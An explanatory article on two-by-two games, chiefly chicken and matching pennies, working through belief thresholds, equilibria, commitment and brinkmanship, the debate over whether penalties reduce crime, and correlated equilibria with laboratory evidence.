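# Chicken and matching pennies: which beliefs about an opponent support which choices

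## How a belief about an opponent supports a choice

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. In the smallest games, two people each choose one of two actions, and the two choices together determine what each person gets. In the game of chicken, for example, two drivers head towards each other, and each can go straight or swerve. Each would like to go straight while the other swerves, but if both go straight they crash. Whether it is sensible for a driver to go straight therefore depends on what they expect the other driver to do. Game theorists call that expectation a belief.

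In the game's payoff table, one player, Row, chooses a row and the other, Column, chooses a column. Each cell lists Row's payoff first and Column's second. In the version below, Column gains more from winning than Row does.

| | Column: Straight | Column: Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: Straight** | 0, 0 | 6, 1 |
| **Row: Swerve** | 1, 10 | 2, 2 |

Choosing "at the same time" means only that neither player knows the other's choice when making their own. A player may also leave the choice to chance. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over the available actions, such as going straight with probability 0.3 and swerving with 0.7. A pure strategy puts all the probability on one action. A profile is a list of strategies, one for each player.

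Row's belief about Column is p, the probability that Column goes straight, and Column's belief about Row is q, the probability that Row goes straight. The arithmetic is the same whether Row thinks of Column as tossing a weighted coin, as having already made a decision that Row cannot guess, or as a stranger from a population in which a share p of drivers go straight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker as saying that other people's acts, like chance events and natural disasters, are facts about an uncertain world, and that a player can have degrees of belief about them.

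### The threshold

The expected payoff of an action is the average of its possible payoffs, weighted by the player's belief about the opponent. A best reply to a belief is an action with the highest expected payoff given that belief, and a belief supports a choice when the choice is a best reply to it. If Row believes Column will go straight with probability p, going straight gives Row 0 with probability p and 6 with probability 1 − p, so its expected payoff is 6(1 − p). Swerving gives 1 with probability p and 2 with probability 1 − p, so its expected payoff is 2 − p. If Row thinks Column is equally likely to do either, the expected payoffs are 3 for going straight and 1.5 for swerving, so that belief supports going straight. At p = 0.9 they are 0.6 and 1.1, so the belief supports swerving.

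Somewhere in between Row is indifferent, and a comparison of gains finds the spot quickly. If Column swerves, Row does better by 4 from going straight (6 instead of 2). If Column goes straight, Row does better by 1 from swerving (1 instead of 0). Straight is the better action as long as 4(1 − p) is larger than p, so the threshold is

p = (gain from Straight if Column swerves) / (that gain + gain from Swerve if Column goes straight) = 4 / (4 + 1) = 4/5.

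Row should go straight if Row believes the chance that Column goes straight is below 4/5, and swerve if Row believes it is above 4/5. Even at three in four, Row should still go straight, because in this table a crash is only slightly worse than giving way. The same calculation gives Column a threshold of 8/(8 + 1) = 8/9.

At the threshold, both actions have the same expected payoff, and so does any mixture of them, because a mixture's expected payoff is a weighted average of theirs. Osborne's textbook chapter *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium* (2004) shows that for any player in a two-by-two game, either one pure strategy is the only best reply or every strategy is a best reply, so a mixture is never the only best reply.

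The size of the payoffs matters as well as their order. If winning gave Row 3 instead of 6, Row would rank the four outcomes exactly as before, but the threshold would drop from 4/5 to 1/2. This calculation assumes that people weigh outcomes by probability, which they do not always do. In a well-known example that Osborne describes, many people prefer a certain $2 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $10 million, an 89% chance of $2 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of $10 million to an 11% chance of $2 million, and no set of payoff numbers fits both preferences. Those choices were hypothetical, however, and people show few such inconsistencies in experiments with ordinary stakes, so the assumption is a fair starting point for laboratory games.

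Some players have no threshold, because one action is better for them whatever they believe about the opponent. In a small example from *M Equilibrium* (Goeree and Louis, 2017), Row chooses Up or Down and Column chooses Left or Right. Row gets 4 from Down and 1 from Up if Column picks Left, and 3 from Down and 2 from Up if Column picks Right. If p is the probability of Left, the expected advantage of Down is 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p, which is positive for every p from 0 to 1. Down is therefore a dominant strategy, an action that gives a strictly higher payoff than every alternative whatever the opponent does. The best-known case is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two suspects does better by informing on the other, whether or not the other informs.

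### Why added constants make no difference

The threshold formula contains only two gains, and each is the difference between Row's two payoffs *in the same column*. Suppose we add 10 to both of Row's payoffs in the column where Column goes straight, changing them from 0 and 1 to 10 and 11. Swerving is still better by 1 there, so the threshold is still 4/5. Row would now get more from a crash (10) than from winning (6), but would still make the same choice as before at every belief. This is because the extra 10 depends only on what Column does, and Row's choice doesn't affect that.

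Morris and Ui (2002), in *Best Response Equivalence*, generalize this point by defining, for each action, the set of beliefs under which the player weakly prefers that action to the alternatives. The definition uses only the payoff differences between two actions against the same behaviour by the opponents, so adding an amount that depends only on the opponents' behaviour leaves these sets unchanged. Multiplying all of a player's payoffs by the same positive number also leaves them unchanged, because it scales every difference equally. Marris, Gemp and Piliouras (2023), in *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games*, use these two facts to reduce the eight payoffs of a two-by-two game to two angles on a circle, one for each player. The reduction works unless a player is indifferent between their two actions whatever the other does.

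A good deal disappears in the shrinking. Take the chicken table and subtract from Row's payoffs 1 in the first column and 6 in the second, then subtract from Column's payoffs 1 in the first row and 10 in the second:

| | Column: Straight | Column: Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: Straight** | −1, −1 | 0, 0 |
| **Row: Swerve** | 0, 0 | −4, −8 |

The thresholds are still 4/5 and 8/9, but these drivers don't care which of them gives way, as long as exactly one does. *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (2010) shows that every game has a counterpart with the same belief sets in which every pure equilibrium pays everyone zero and no other pure profile pays anyone more. So two games can have identical belief sets even though the players' interests clash in one and coincide in the other, and a belief set doesn't indicate whether an outcome is good for the players.

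The result depends on players choosing by belief and expected payoff. A player who follows the maximin rule, which is to pick the strategy whose worst result is least bad, needs no belief, but the constants can change that player's choice. In the original table a maximin Row swerves, because the worst result of swerving is 1 and the worst result of going straight is 0. With the bonus of 10, the worst results are 2 and 6, so Row goes straight. Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026), in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, use the fact that payoff shifts can change maximin choices without changing best replies. Starting from any equilibrium, they hold best replies fixed and shift the payoffs until players who follow maximin do at least as well as in that equilibrium.

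### The square of beliefs

A square can show both players' beliefs, with Row's belief p along the bottom and Column's belief q up the side, each running from 0 to 1. Each point is a pair of beliefs. Row's threshold is a vertical line, because Row's choice depends on p alone, and Column's threshold is a horizontal line. In chicken the lines are at p = 4/5 and q = 8/9. They divide the square into four rectangles, and the beliefs inside each rectangle support one pure profile. Row goes straight to the left of the vertical line, and Column goes straight below the horizontal line. The bottom-left rectangle, including its edges, is the belief set of the profile in which both go straight and crash, because each driver thinks the other is likely enough to give way. Both players are indifferent where the lines cross, and only that point supports a profile in which both mix.

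In Osborne's game Bach or Stravinsky, two people want to go to a concert together. Row gets 2 and Column 1 if both choose Bach, Row gets 1 and Column 2 if both choose Stravinsky, and both get 0 if they choose differently. Row chooses Bach if Row believes the probability that Column will do so is above 1/3, and Column chooses Bach if Column believes the probability that Row will do so is above 2/3. The pairs of beliefs that support each outcome form a rectangle in the unit square, with one player's belief on each axis. The rectangles for both choosing Bach and both choosing Stravinsky each have an area of 2/9. The largest rectangle, with an area of 4/9, contains the beliefs that lead each person to their own favourite, and the smallest, with an area of 1/9, contains those that lead each to the other's favourite.

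The area measures how wide a range of beliefs leads to the same pair of choices, not how often people hold those beliefs. The couple would miss each other at their favourite concerts four times in nine if their two beliefs were drawn independently and evenly from the whole square, but people do not form beliefs that way. For example, a couple who have gone to Bach every week for a year will both have beliefs near the top-right corner.

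A Nash equilibrium is a profile in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the other's. Osborne (2004), in *Nash Equilibrium*, separates this into two conditions, that each player chooses the best action given a belief and that the belief is correct, and Goeree and Louis divide it in the same way. For a pure profile, the correct beliefs lie at a corner of the square, so the profile is an equilibrium exactly when its belief set contains that corner. If Row goes straight and Column swerves, the correct beliefs are p = 0 and q = 1, the top-left corner. That corner lies inside the rectangle that supports those choices, so the profile is an equilibrium. If both go straight, the correct beliefs are p = 1 and q = 1, the top-right corner, where both drivers would rather swerve, so the profile is not an equilibrium.

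### Three kinds of two-by-two game

In a 2 × 2 game without ties, a player never gets the same payoff from both actions against a given action of the opponent. Row therefore has one better action against each of Column's two actions, which makes four possible patterns, and Column has four as well. Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues (2017), in *A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games*, sort the sixteen combinations by their equilibria.

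| Kind of game | Combinations | Nash equilibria | Thresholds inside the square |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one player has a dominant strategy | 12 | One pure | None or one |
| Coordination games and chicken | 2 | Two pure, one mixed | Two |
| Matching pennies | 2 | One mixed | Two |

In matching pennies each player shows one side of a coin. Row wants the sides to match, and Column wants them to differ. In an uneven version, the payoffs, with Row's listed first, are (1, 0) if both show Heads, (5, 0) if both show Tails, (0, 5) if Row shows Heads and Column Tails, and (0, 1) if Row shows Tails and Column Heads. In every pure profile, one player would gain by switching. If both show Heads, Column would switch to Tails, then Row would switch to Tails, then Column would switch back to Heads, and then Row would too. Each of the four pure profiles still has a rectangle of beliefs that supports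 it, but none of these rectangles contains the corner where each player is certain that the other will make the choice in that profile.

Chicken looks like the opposite of a coordination game, since its pure equilibria have the drivers doing different things. The difference lies in the names. Keep Row's actions in their order and list Column's Swerve first:

| | Column: Swerve | Column: Straight |
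|---|---|---|
| **Row: Straight** | 6, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Row: Swerve** | 2, 2 | 1, 10 |

The first row and first column can be renamed "Row goes first", and the second row and second column "Column goes first". The equilibria are then the two cells in which the drivers agree, and Row prefers one while Column prefers the other, much as in Bach or Stravinsky. *Ising model versus normal form game* (2009) notes that exchanging rows or columns only renames actions and does not change the equilibria. The renaming is harmless as long as each driver knows who is Row and who is Column. It may affect how people learn, though. Pangallo and colleagues find that the two versions are equivalent under simple evolutionary dynamics but not under the richer learning rule they study. No renaming turns matching pennies into either version, because matching pennies has no pure equilibrium and renaming cannot create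 one.

Marris and colleagues find fifteen classes when they also allow ties. *The graph structure of two-player games* (2022) proves that if repeatedly removing dominated strategies does not solve a two-player game, every remaining strategy is part of a smaller game within it that is a weak form of matching pennies or coordination.

### What support leaves open

A belief can support a choice without being reasonable. Row's thresholds depend only on Row's payoffs, so Row can work them out without knowing anything about Column's interests. Suppose Column drives an armoured lorry and gets 3 from a crash instead of 0. Going straight is now dominant for Column, who gets 3 rather than 1 if Row goes straight and 10 rather than 2 if Row swerves. Row's payoffs have not changed, so every p below 4/5 still supports going straight. But to hold such a belief, Row must think there is more than a one-in-five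 chance that Column will swerve, which is worse for Column whatever Row does. If Row knows about the lorry and thinks Column is sensible, Row has no grounds for that belief. Judging whether a belief is reasonable therefore requires knowing the opponent's payoffs and having some view of how the opponent thinks. Epistemic game theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy surveys, studies what rational players will do when they recognise one another as rational.

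A reasonable belief can still be false. In the original game, Row may expect Column to swerve because Row thinks Column expects Row to go straight. Column may reason the same way about Row. Both then go straight and crash, though neither has reasoned badly. Whether a belief is correct depends on what the other player does, which the payoff table does not determine in a game like chicken. To explain how players could come to hold correct beliefs, Osborne assumes that each has learned what a typical opponent does by playing many times against changing opponents from a large population. Two strangers who meet once have no such experience.

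## The three equilibria of chicken and the beliefs behind each

In *Common Sense and Nuclear Warfare* (1959), Russell compared the brinkmanship of East and West during the nuclear stalemate to a game played by reckless young drivers. Brinkmanship means pushing a dispute towards disaster so that the other side gives in first. In the drivers' game, two fast cars head towards each other from opposite ends of a long straight road, each keeping the wheels of one side on the white line. The first driver to leave the line hears the other shout "Chicken!" as they pass. Russell complained that people think the boys decadent, though they risk only their own lives, while each side admires its own statesmen for taking the same gamble with hundreds of millions of other lives. The economist Thomas Schelling took up the comparison in *Arms and Influence* (1966), and Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah published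 a study of the game itself, *The Game of Chicken*, the same year.

A game is chicken if each player ranks the four outcomes in this order, from best to worst: going straight while the other swerves, both swerving, swerving alone, and crashing. The chicken table, which comes from Goeree and Louis, follows this order for both players. If both instead preferred a crash to swerving alone, going straight would be dominant for both and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma.

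### Solving the game

If Row is certain to swerve, Column gets 10 from going straight and 2 from swerving, so Column goes straight. If Column is certain to go straight, Row gets 1 from swerving and 0 from going straight, so Row swerves. Each choice is a best reply to the other, so Row Swerve and Column Straight is an equilibrium. Exchanging the roles gives a second equilibrium, Row Straight and Column Swerve.

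If one player is certain to take a particular action, the other has a strictly better reply, so no equilibrium has just one player mixing. In any further equilibrium, both must mix. Row is willing to mix only when indifferent between the two actions, which requires Column to go straight with probability 4/5. Column is willing to mix only when Row goes straight with probability 8/9. The third and last equilibrium is therefore p = 4/5 and q = 8/9.

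In the mixed equilibrium, Row's expected payoff is 6 × 1/5 = 6/5, and Column's is 10 × 1/9 = 10/9. The drivers crash with probability 8/9 × 4/5 = 32/45, or about 71% of the time. Both payoffs are only slightly above the 1 that either driver can guarantee by swerving, and below the 2 that each would get if both swerved. The drivers could do better by following a shared signal, such as a traffic light, that assigns one to go and the other to stop.

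### Which beliefs lead where

The thresholds of 4/5 for Row and 8/9 for Column divide the square of beliefs into four rectangles. The table lists each rectangle's area next to the probability that its outcome occurs when both players use their equilibrium mixes.

| Row, Column | Row's belief | Column's belief | Share of the square | Chance in the mixed equilibrium | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
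| Straight, Straight | p ≤ 4/5 | q ≤ 8/9 | 32/45 | 32/45 | No |
| Swerve, Straight | p ≥ 4/5 | q ≤ 8/9 | 8/45 | 4/45 | Yes |
| Straight, Swerve | p ≤ 4/5 | q ≥ 8/9 | 4/45 | 8/45 | Yes |
| Swerve, Swerve | p ≥ 4/5 | q ≥ 8/9 | 1/45 | 1/45 | No |

The crash has by far the largest belief set, but it is not an equilibrium because both drivers' beliefs are wrong, even though each driver's choice fits that driver's belief. Malone (2016) draws the political lesson in *Nuclear Weapons, Brinkmanship, and Deterrence* that two rational sides can still collide if each believes the other will swerve at the last second.

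But neither belief is necessarily foolish. If Row goes straight while believing there is a three in four chance that Column will too, Row already expects a crash as the most likely result, so one crash would be little evidence that Row judges people badly.

Both drivers are also wrong about each other when both swerve. To choose swerving, Row must think Column is at least 80% likely to go straight, and Column must be nearly 89% sure that Row will go straight. Because both are too pessimistic, each gets 2, which is more than either gets in the mixed equilibrium.

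The beliefs that support the pure equilibrium Column wins cover twice the area of those that support the one Row wins. Column has more to gain from going straight, so Column does so under a wider range of beliefs and gives way only when almost certain that Row will go straight. Row gives way when slightly less certain that Column will go straight.

The belief set of the mixed equilibrium is the single point where the two thresholds cross, so it has no area. Both players are indifferent at that point, so these beliefs also support every other profile, pure or mixed, and give neither player a reason to choose the equilibrium probabilities over any others. If only one player mixes, the belief set is a line segment. For example, Row mixing while Column goes straight requires p = 4/5 and q no greater than 8/9.

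The probability of a crash in the mixed equilibrium equals the crash region's share of the square, though the two figures measure different things. Row's threshold, 4/5, is the width of the region where *Row* goes straight, but it is also the rate at which *Column* goes straight in the mixed equilibrium. Likewise, Column's threshold, 8/9, sets the size of the region where Column goes straight and the rate at which Row does. Both crash figures are the product of the two thresholds, so they are equal. For the two pure equilibria, the figures are swapped, so each one's share of the square equals the probability of the other's outcome in the mixed equilibrium.

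The best-supported profile in chicken depends on the payoffs. Suppose a crash paid each driver −100 instead of 0. Row's threshold would fall to 4/105 and Column's to 8/109, so the beliefs that lead to a crash would fill about 0.3% of the square and those that lead both to swerve about 89%. This is surely a better picture of a real road collision, let alone a nuclear war. The most widely supported profile would still not be an equilibrium, because each driver would rather go straight if they knew the other was going to swerve.

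### Why the opponent's payoffs set the mix

Row mixes in equilibrium only when indifferent between going straight and swerving, so Column must go straight at a rate equal to Row's threshold. That threshold depends only on Row's payoffs, so Row's payoffs alone determine Column's rate. By the same reasoning, Column's payoffs alone determine Row's rate. This argument applies to any two-by-two game with an equilibrium in which both players mix, as long as the change in payoffs leaves such an equilibrium in place.

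If Column's prize for winning doubles from 10 to 20, Column's gain from going straight against a Row who swerves rises from 8 to 18, and the threshold rises from 8/9 to 18/19. In the new mixed equilibrium, Column still goes straight 4/5 of the time, but Row, whose payoffs haven't changed, goes straight 18/19 of the time instead of 8/9. Column's expected payoff falls slightly, from 10/9 to 20/19, because Row swerves less often.

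This result makes sense once the effect of the prize at a given belief is separated from the change in the belief. Suppose Column thinks Row will go straight with probability 0.92. With a prize of 10, going straight is worth 0.8 to Column and swerving 1.08, so Column swerves. With a prize of 20, going straight is worth 1.6, so Column goes straight. At any fixed belief, a larger prize can only make going straight more attractive. But Column keeps mixing only if the two choices are equally good, and with a larger prize that requires Row to go straight more often. In the new mixed equilibrium, Column therefore believes Row is more likely to go straight, while Column's own probability of going straight is unchanged.

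The calculation doesn't show how Row would become more aggressive by exactly the right amount, and in chicken there is good reason to doubt that Row would. If Row keeps to the old mix, a Column with a larger prize strictly prefers to go straight. If Column goes straight more than 4/5 of the time, Row should swerve, which makes going straight even better for Column. The players then move away from the new mix and towards the pure equilibrium that Column wins.

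### Do penalties reduce crime?

Political scientists and economists have argued about this rule since the 1980s, mostly with a different game in mind. Wittman (1985) raised the problem in *Counter-intuitive results in game theory*, and Tsebelis (1989) used it in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis* to attack a common style of policy advice. Tsebelis argued that staying at home without an umbrella because it will probably rain is a problem for decision theory, since the weather doesn't respond to what anyone does. Speeding when the police might be patrolling is a game, because the police respond to drivers. He called treating the second case like the first the Robinson Crusoe fallacy. In his account of the game, a heavier penalty changes how often the police enforce the law but not how often people break it.

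In a small example, a driver gains 1 by speeding but pays a fine of 2 if there is a patrol. A patrol costs the police 1, and catching a speeder is worth 4 to them. There is no pure equilibrium, because drivers speed if the police never patrol and stop if they always do, while the police patrol if drivers always speed and stop if they never do. The police are indifferent about patrolling when drivers speed a quarter of the time, since 4 × 1/4 = 1. Drivers are indifferent about speeding when the police patrol half the time, since 2 × 1/2 = 1. If the fine doubles to 4, patrols fall from a half to a quarter of the time, but drivers still speed a quarter of the time.

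Critics mostly accepted this arithmetic but disputed whether it described policing. In the exchange *Crime and Punishment* (Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis 1990), William Bianco argued that a game played once is the wrong model because police and criminals meet repeatedly. Peter Ordeshook objected that the model included only two players and said Tsebelis had made technical errors. Tsebelis defended his original analysis. Weissing and Ostrom (1991) thought that the attack on decision theory had survived the commentaries, but that the result about payoffs held only in some cases.

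Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992), in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?*, named the result the Payoff Irrelevance Proposition and identified two limits to it. The first is that it fails if the policy-maker moves first. Suppose the police announce that they will patrol 30% of the time, and everyone knows they will keep to it. With a fine of 2, speeding has an expected payoff of 1 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.4, so drivers speed. With a fine of 4, the payoff is 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.2, so they stop. Decision theory predicts drivers' behavior correctly here because the patrol rate is fixed and does not depend on what drivers do.

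Second, even when both sides move at once, the proposition holds only if each side has a few separate options and the changes in payoffs are small. If the fine in the example fell to 1/2, drivers would gain from speeding even with a patrol on every road, so everyone would speed and the police would always patrol. *Penalty and crime with lumpy choices* (Franckx, 2002) quotes Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's comparison with a shopper, who may ignore a fall in the price of apples if he must buy fifty or none, but might take two or three if he can buy them singly. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen found that when criminals and police can adjust their efforts by degrees, there are equilibria without mixing in which penalties do affect crime.

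Tsebelis replied in 1993 with a model in which even large changes in the penalty do not change the criminals' mix of strategies, and he attributed his critics' result to the non-linear payoffs they had chosen. Franckx then built a model that allows for both findings. A person chooses among several levels of spending on, say, pollution control, and an agency that cannot commit in advance decides whether to inspect. For some schedules of fines, the equilibrium is pure, with the agency always inspecting and the person choosing the level that minimizes the total of cost and fine. Changes in the fines then affect the person's choice in the ordinary way, but only if they are large enough.

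For other schedules the person mixes between two levels. The probability of an inspection equals the money saved by choosing the cheaper level, divided by the extra fine for doing so, so doubling both fines halves that probability. The probability that the person chooses each level depends on the agency's costs and benefits, not on the fines, as Tsebelis had claimed. But the fines also determine which two levels the person mixes between, so a large change in them can change behaviour, as Hirshleifer and Rasmusen had claimed. Franckx assumes that the agency does not keep the fines. If it did, a heavier fine would raise its reward for catching offenders, and the equilibrium rate of offending would fall.

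Rasmusen (1992), in *Comment on Tullock, Hechter, and Wildavsky*, shows that the proposition is still informative when limited. His example is an American football team that can pass the ball or run with it, against a defence that prepares for one or the other. The attacking team's captain becomes jealous of the players who catch his passes, so each pass lowers his payoff by c. In equilibrium he passes 4/15 of the time whatever c is. The defence, knowing how he feels, prepares for a run with probability 3/5 + c/15, so the more he hates passing, the less it guards against passes. Rasmusen calls this an "interesting prediction", and it makes intuitive sense, since teams do leave an opponent's weak side unguarded.

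But this holds only if the defence knows about the jealousy. Rasmusen next supposes that the defence cannot tell whether c is 0 or 1 and thinks the two equally likely. The jealous captain then never passes, a captain without jealousy passes 8/15 of the time, and the average probability of a pass is still 4/15. So a player's own payoffs do affect that player's choices when the opponent cannot see them. The same happens in chicken if Column's prize doubles without Row knowing. Row still goes straight 8/9 of the time. Column now expects 20/9 from going straight and 10/9 from swerving, so Column goes straight every time.

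These replies leave the theorem intact but remove most of its value as advice about crime. A heavier penalty has no effect on offending only if the police cannot commit to a rate of patrols, gain nothing from the fine itself, and patrol less when they notice that offenders have become warier. Those conditions may hold for some inspectorates, but the claim is too strong as a general one about punishment, and laboratory players do respond to their own payoffs. Tsebelis's complaint about method is stronger, because anyone who predicts the effect of a fine while holding patrols fixed ignores the police's response, which is half of the problem. He also confined the claim to games without a pure equilibrium, which excludes chicken, where doubling Column's prize changes neither of the two pure equilibria.

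### Throwing away the steering wheel

Police who announce a patrol rate and keep to it are making a commitment, and in chicken a commitment can decide the game. The standard example is a driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window. If Column sees Row do this, Column's belief q rises to 1, above 8/9, and Column swerves. Row gets 6 by giving up the ability to swerve. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalls the general idea that the power to constrain an opponent may depend on the power to bind oneself. He thought of it in graduate school while reading reviews of the founding book of game theory, which he had not read.

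Throwing out the steering wheel helps Row only by changing Column's belief. If Column is looking at the radio when it happens, q doesn't change, and if q was below 8/9 the cars collide. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union has built a machine that will automatically destroy the world if anyone attacks, but the government delays announcing it for a few days, and the attack comes first. A bluff can work just as well as a real commitment. If Row throws out a spare wheel and keeps the real one, Row wins if Column is fooled and can still swerve if Column is not.

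Column may also be only partly convinced that Row's wheel is gone. Let w be the probability Column gives to its being gone, and suppose Column thinks that a Row who still has a wheel is equally likely to go straight or swerve. Then q = w + (1 − w)/2, and Column swerves only if q is above 8/9, which requires w to be above 7/9. If Column throws out the wheel instead and Row reasons in the same way, Row swerves once it is more than 60% sure the wheel is gone, because Row has less to win and so has a lower threshold, 4/5.

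Governments can't prove they won't back down by throwing away a steering wheel, as a driver in chicken can, so they find it harder to keep a threat from sounding like a bluff. Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence*, points out that nations have bluffed, and that they have also made sincere threats and then changed their minds. Some threats are believed without such effort. Schelling remarks that when Churchill said the British would fight on the beaches, nobody imagined he had needed to deliberate over whether it was the right policy. Threats to fight over someone else's territory are harder to make believable.

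A reputation for good sense can be a handicap, which *The Art of Commitment* describes as a paradox of deterrence. Suppose Row can still steer but promises to go straight whatever happens. If Column also goes straight, Row will get 0 by keeping the promise and 1 by swerving, so a sensible Row will swerve at the last moment. Column therefore has no reason to believe the promise if he thinks Row is sensible. He is more likely to believe that Row will go straight if Row is known to be reckless or seems not to have noticed the other car.

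The worse the crash would be, the less believable a threat has to be. If the payoff from a crash is −100, Column should swerve once the chance of Row going straight passes 8/109, or about 7%. A threat can therefore work even if it will probably not be carried out, which is why brinkmanship can work between governments that would both hate to fight. Schelling's account of the Hungarian uprising of 1956 fits this pattern. In his view, the West stayed out because the Soviet Union was strong enough, and *likely enough* to react with force, that Hungary was not worth the risk.

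If both drivers throw out their steering wheels at the same moment, they crash. Each correctly believes that the other can't swerve, but neither can act on that belief. Being able to commit only moves the problem to an earlier stage. We can see this by treating the decision to throw out the wheel as a game of its own. Suppose that if both keep their wheels, they play the mixed equilibrium, which is worth 6/5 to Row and 10/9 to Column.

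| | Column: Throw | Column: Keep |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: Throw** | 0, 0 | 6, 1 |
| **Row: Keep** | 1, 10 | 6/5, 10/9 |

Each player ranks the outcomes in the same order as before, so this is still chicken. Row should throw unless the chance that Column will throw is above 24/29, and Column should throw unless the chance that Row will throw is above 80/89. Both thresholds are a little higher than in the original game because keeping the wheel when the other driver keeps theirs is now worth less than 2. The beliefs that lead to a crash fill 74% of the square instead of 71%.

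A driver can escape this only by committing first and being seen to do so, because the other driver, having seen the steering wheel thrown out, then does better to keep theirs and swerve. In a crisis between states, both sides may commit before either notices what the other has done. The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn, author of *On Escalation*, feared that governments would keep playing because the prestige they won each time came to seem more real than the danger of war. He warned that they might learn only after peace had failed that two sides cannot both stand firm on incompatible positions.

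## Signals, roles and populations in chicken: how players could come to hold matching beliefs

Drivers who can't commit by throwing out the steering wheel still need opposite expectations to reach a pure equilibrium, but the rules of the game don't determine which driver should expect the other to give way.

In *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, Aumann (1987) asks why players should expect each other to play an equilibrium. Row would play their part only if they believed Column would, and Column would play theirs only if they believed Row would. Aumann writes that to many people this will sound like "a plain old circular argument". Drivers can avoid the circularity by basing their beliefs on a signal that both have reason to heed, a visible difference between them, or what they have seen other drivers do.

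### A private recommendation

Aumann's version of chicken is symmetric, and mutual swerving pays well in it.

| | Column: Straight | Column: Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: Straight** | 0, 0 | 7, 2 |
| **Row: Swerve** | 2, 7 | 6, 6 |

A driver gains 1 by going straight if the other swerves, and gains 2 by swerving if the other goes straight, so both thresholds are 1/3. In the mixed equilibrium, each driver goes straight with probability 1/3 and has an expected payoff of 14/3, or about 4.67.

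Suppose a mediator picks one of the three outcomes without a crash, each with probability 1/3, and privately tells each driver only their own move. If Row hears "straight", Column must have heard "swerve". Row's belief is then p = 0, and going straight gives 7 while swerving gives 6. If Row hears "swerve", Column is equally likely to have heard either word, so p = 1/2. Swerving then gives 4 on average and going straight gives 3.5. The same holds for Column, so each driver does best by following the advice if they expect the other to follow it. Each gets (7 + 2 + 6)/3 = 5 on average. Neither the mixed equilibrium nor any lottery among the three equilibria gives both drivers that much.

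Aumann calls a distribution over outcomes a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by departing from the suggestions while the others follow them. He shows that each suggestion can be checked separately. A player who hears a suggestion works out how likely the opponent is to have heard each possible suggestion, given their own, and these probabilities become the player's belief about what the opponent will do. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if, for every suggestion that can occur, this belief supports following the suggestion.

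The advice has to be private. If both drivers knew that both had been told to swerve, each would go straight. Row swerves only because, as far as Row knows, Column may have been told to go straight. The drivers don't need a mediator, however. *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies* (Forges and Ray, 2024) describes the example Aumann used to introduce the idea in 1974, in which a device produces A, B or C with equal probability. One player learns only whether it produced A, and the other only whether it produced C. If the first goes straight after A, the second goes straight after C, and each otherwise swerves, the result is the same three outcomes.

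The thresholds limit how often a signal can get both drivers to swerve. In the running chicken game, let a be the probability that the mediator picks the outcome Row wins, b the outcome Column wins, and d mutual swerving. On hearing "swerve", Row believes p = b/(b + d). For Row to follow the signal, this must be at least 4/5, so b must be at least 4d. Column believes q = a/(a + d), which must be at least 8/9, so a must be at least 8d. The three probabilities add up to at most 1, so d can't exceed 1/13. At that limit, Row wins with probability 8/13 and Column with probability 4/13.

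This signal gives Row 54/13, or about 4.15, and Column 50/13, or about 3.85, more than three times what they expect in the mixed equilibrium. But mutual swerving gives each driver only 2 in this table, so there is little point in recommending it. If the mediator instead let Row win two times in three and Column the rest, Row would get 4.33 and Column 4. A signal can also do harm. Suppose the mediator recommends "straight" to both drivers with probability 8/11, to Row alone with probability 2/11 and to Column alone with probability 1/11. Each driver who hears "straight" is then exactly at their threshold, so the advice is still a correlated equilibrium, but it leaves both slightly worse off than the mixed equilibrium does.

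Aumann's main theorem concerns players who have no mediator. Suppose they start with the same probabilities for everything that might happen, including their own choices, and differ only in what they have learned since. If each always chooses a best reply given what they know, the distribution of their choices is a correlated equilibrium. Duffy and Feltovich (2010), in *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, report the economist Faruk Gul's objection that the assumption of shared starting probabilities is hard to justify. In chicken, only this assumption rules out two drivers who are each convinced that the other always swerves. They would crash whenever they met, and a certain crash is not a correlated equilibrium.

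### Do people follow the advice?

Cason and Sharma (2007), in *Recommended Play and Correlated Equilibria*, tested private recommendations in a chicken game that paid 3 each for a crash, 48 and 9 when one player won, and 39 each for mutual swerving. They recommended each one-sided outcome with probability 0.375 and mutual swerving with probability 0.25. People followed about 80% of the recommendations but were reluctant to follow some. A player told to swerve had a 60% chance of facing someone told to go straight, which is exactly the probability at which swerving and going straight have the same expected payoff. Any suspicion that the other player might ignore a recommendation to go straight could therefore make going straight the better choice.

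People followed the recommendations when they played against robots that always followed them. They did so even when other people received the robots' earnings, so concern about the other side's payoff can't explain why people often didn't follow them when playing each other. Cason and Sharma attribute this to doubt about what the other player expected and would do.

Duffy and Feltovich tested whether people follow advice because it is self-enforcing or because it could earn them more money. In their game, a crash paid both players 0 and mutual swerving paid both 7. If only one swerved, that player got 3 and the other got 9. Swerving therefore earns more on average when the opponent's chance of going straight is above the threshold of 2/5. They ran 16 sessions with 12 people in each, using one of four recommendation schemes per session. Everyone played 20 rounds with recommendations and 20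 without, against changing opponents, and knew the probabilities behind the recommendations.

| Scheme | Chance the other heard "straight", after hearing "straight" | The same, after hearing "swerve" | Payoff if all follow | Share followed | Actual average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good: three non-crash outcomes, 1/3 each | 0 | 1/2 | 6.33 | 73% | 5.44 |
| Nash: two one-sided wins, 1/2 each | 0 | 1 | 6.00 | 67% | 5.65 |
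| Bad: crash 1/5, one-sided wins 2/5 each | 1/3 | 1 | 4.80 | 54% | 5.18 |
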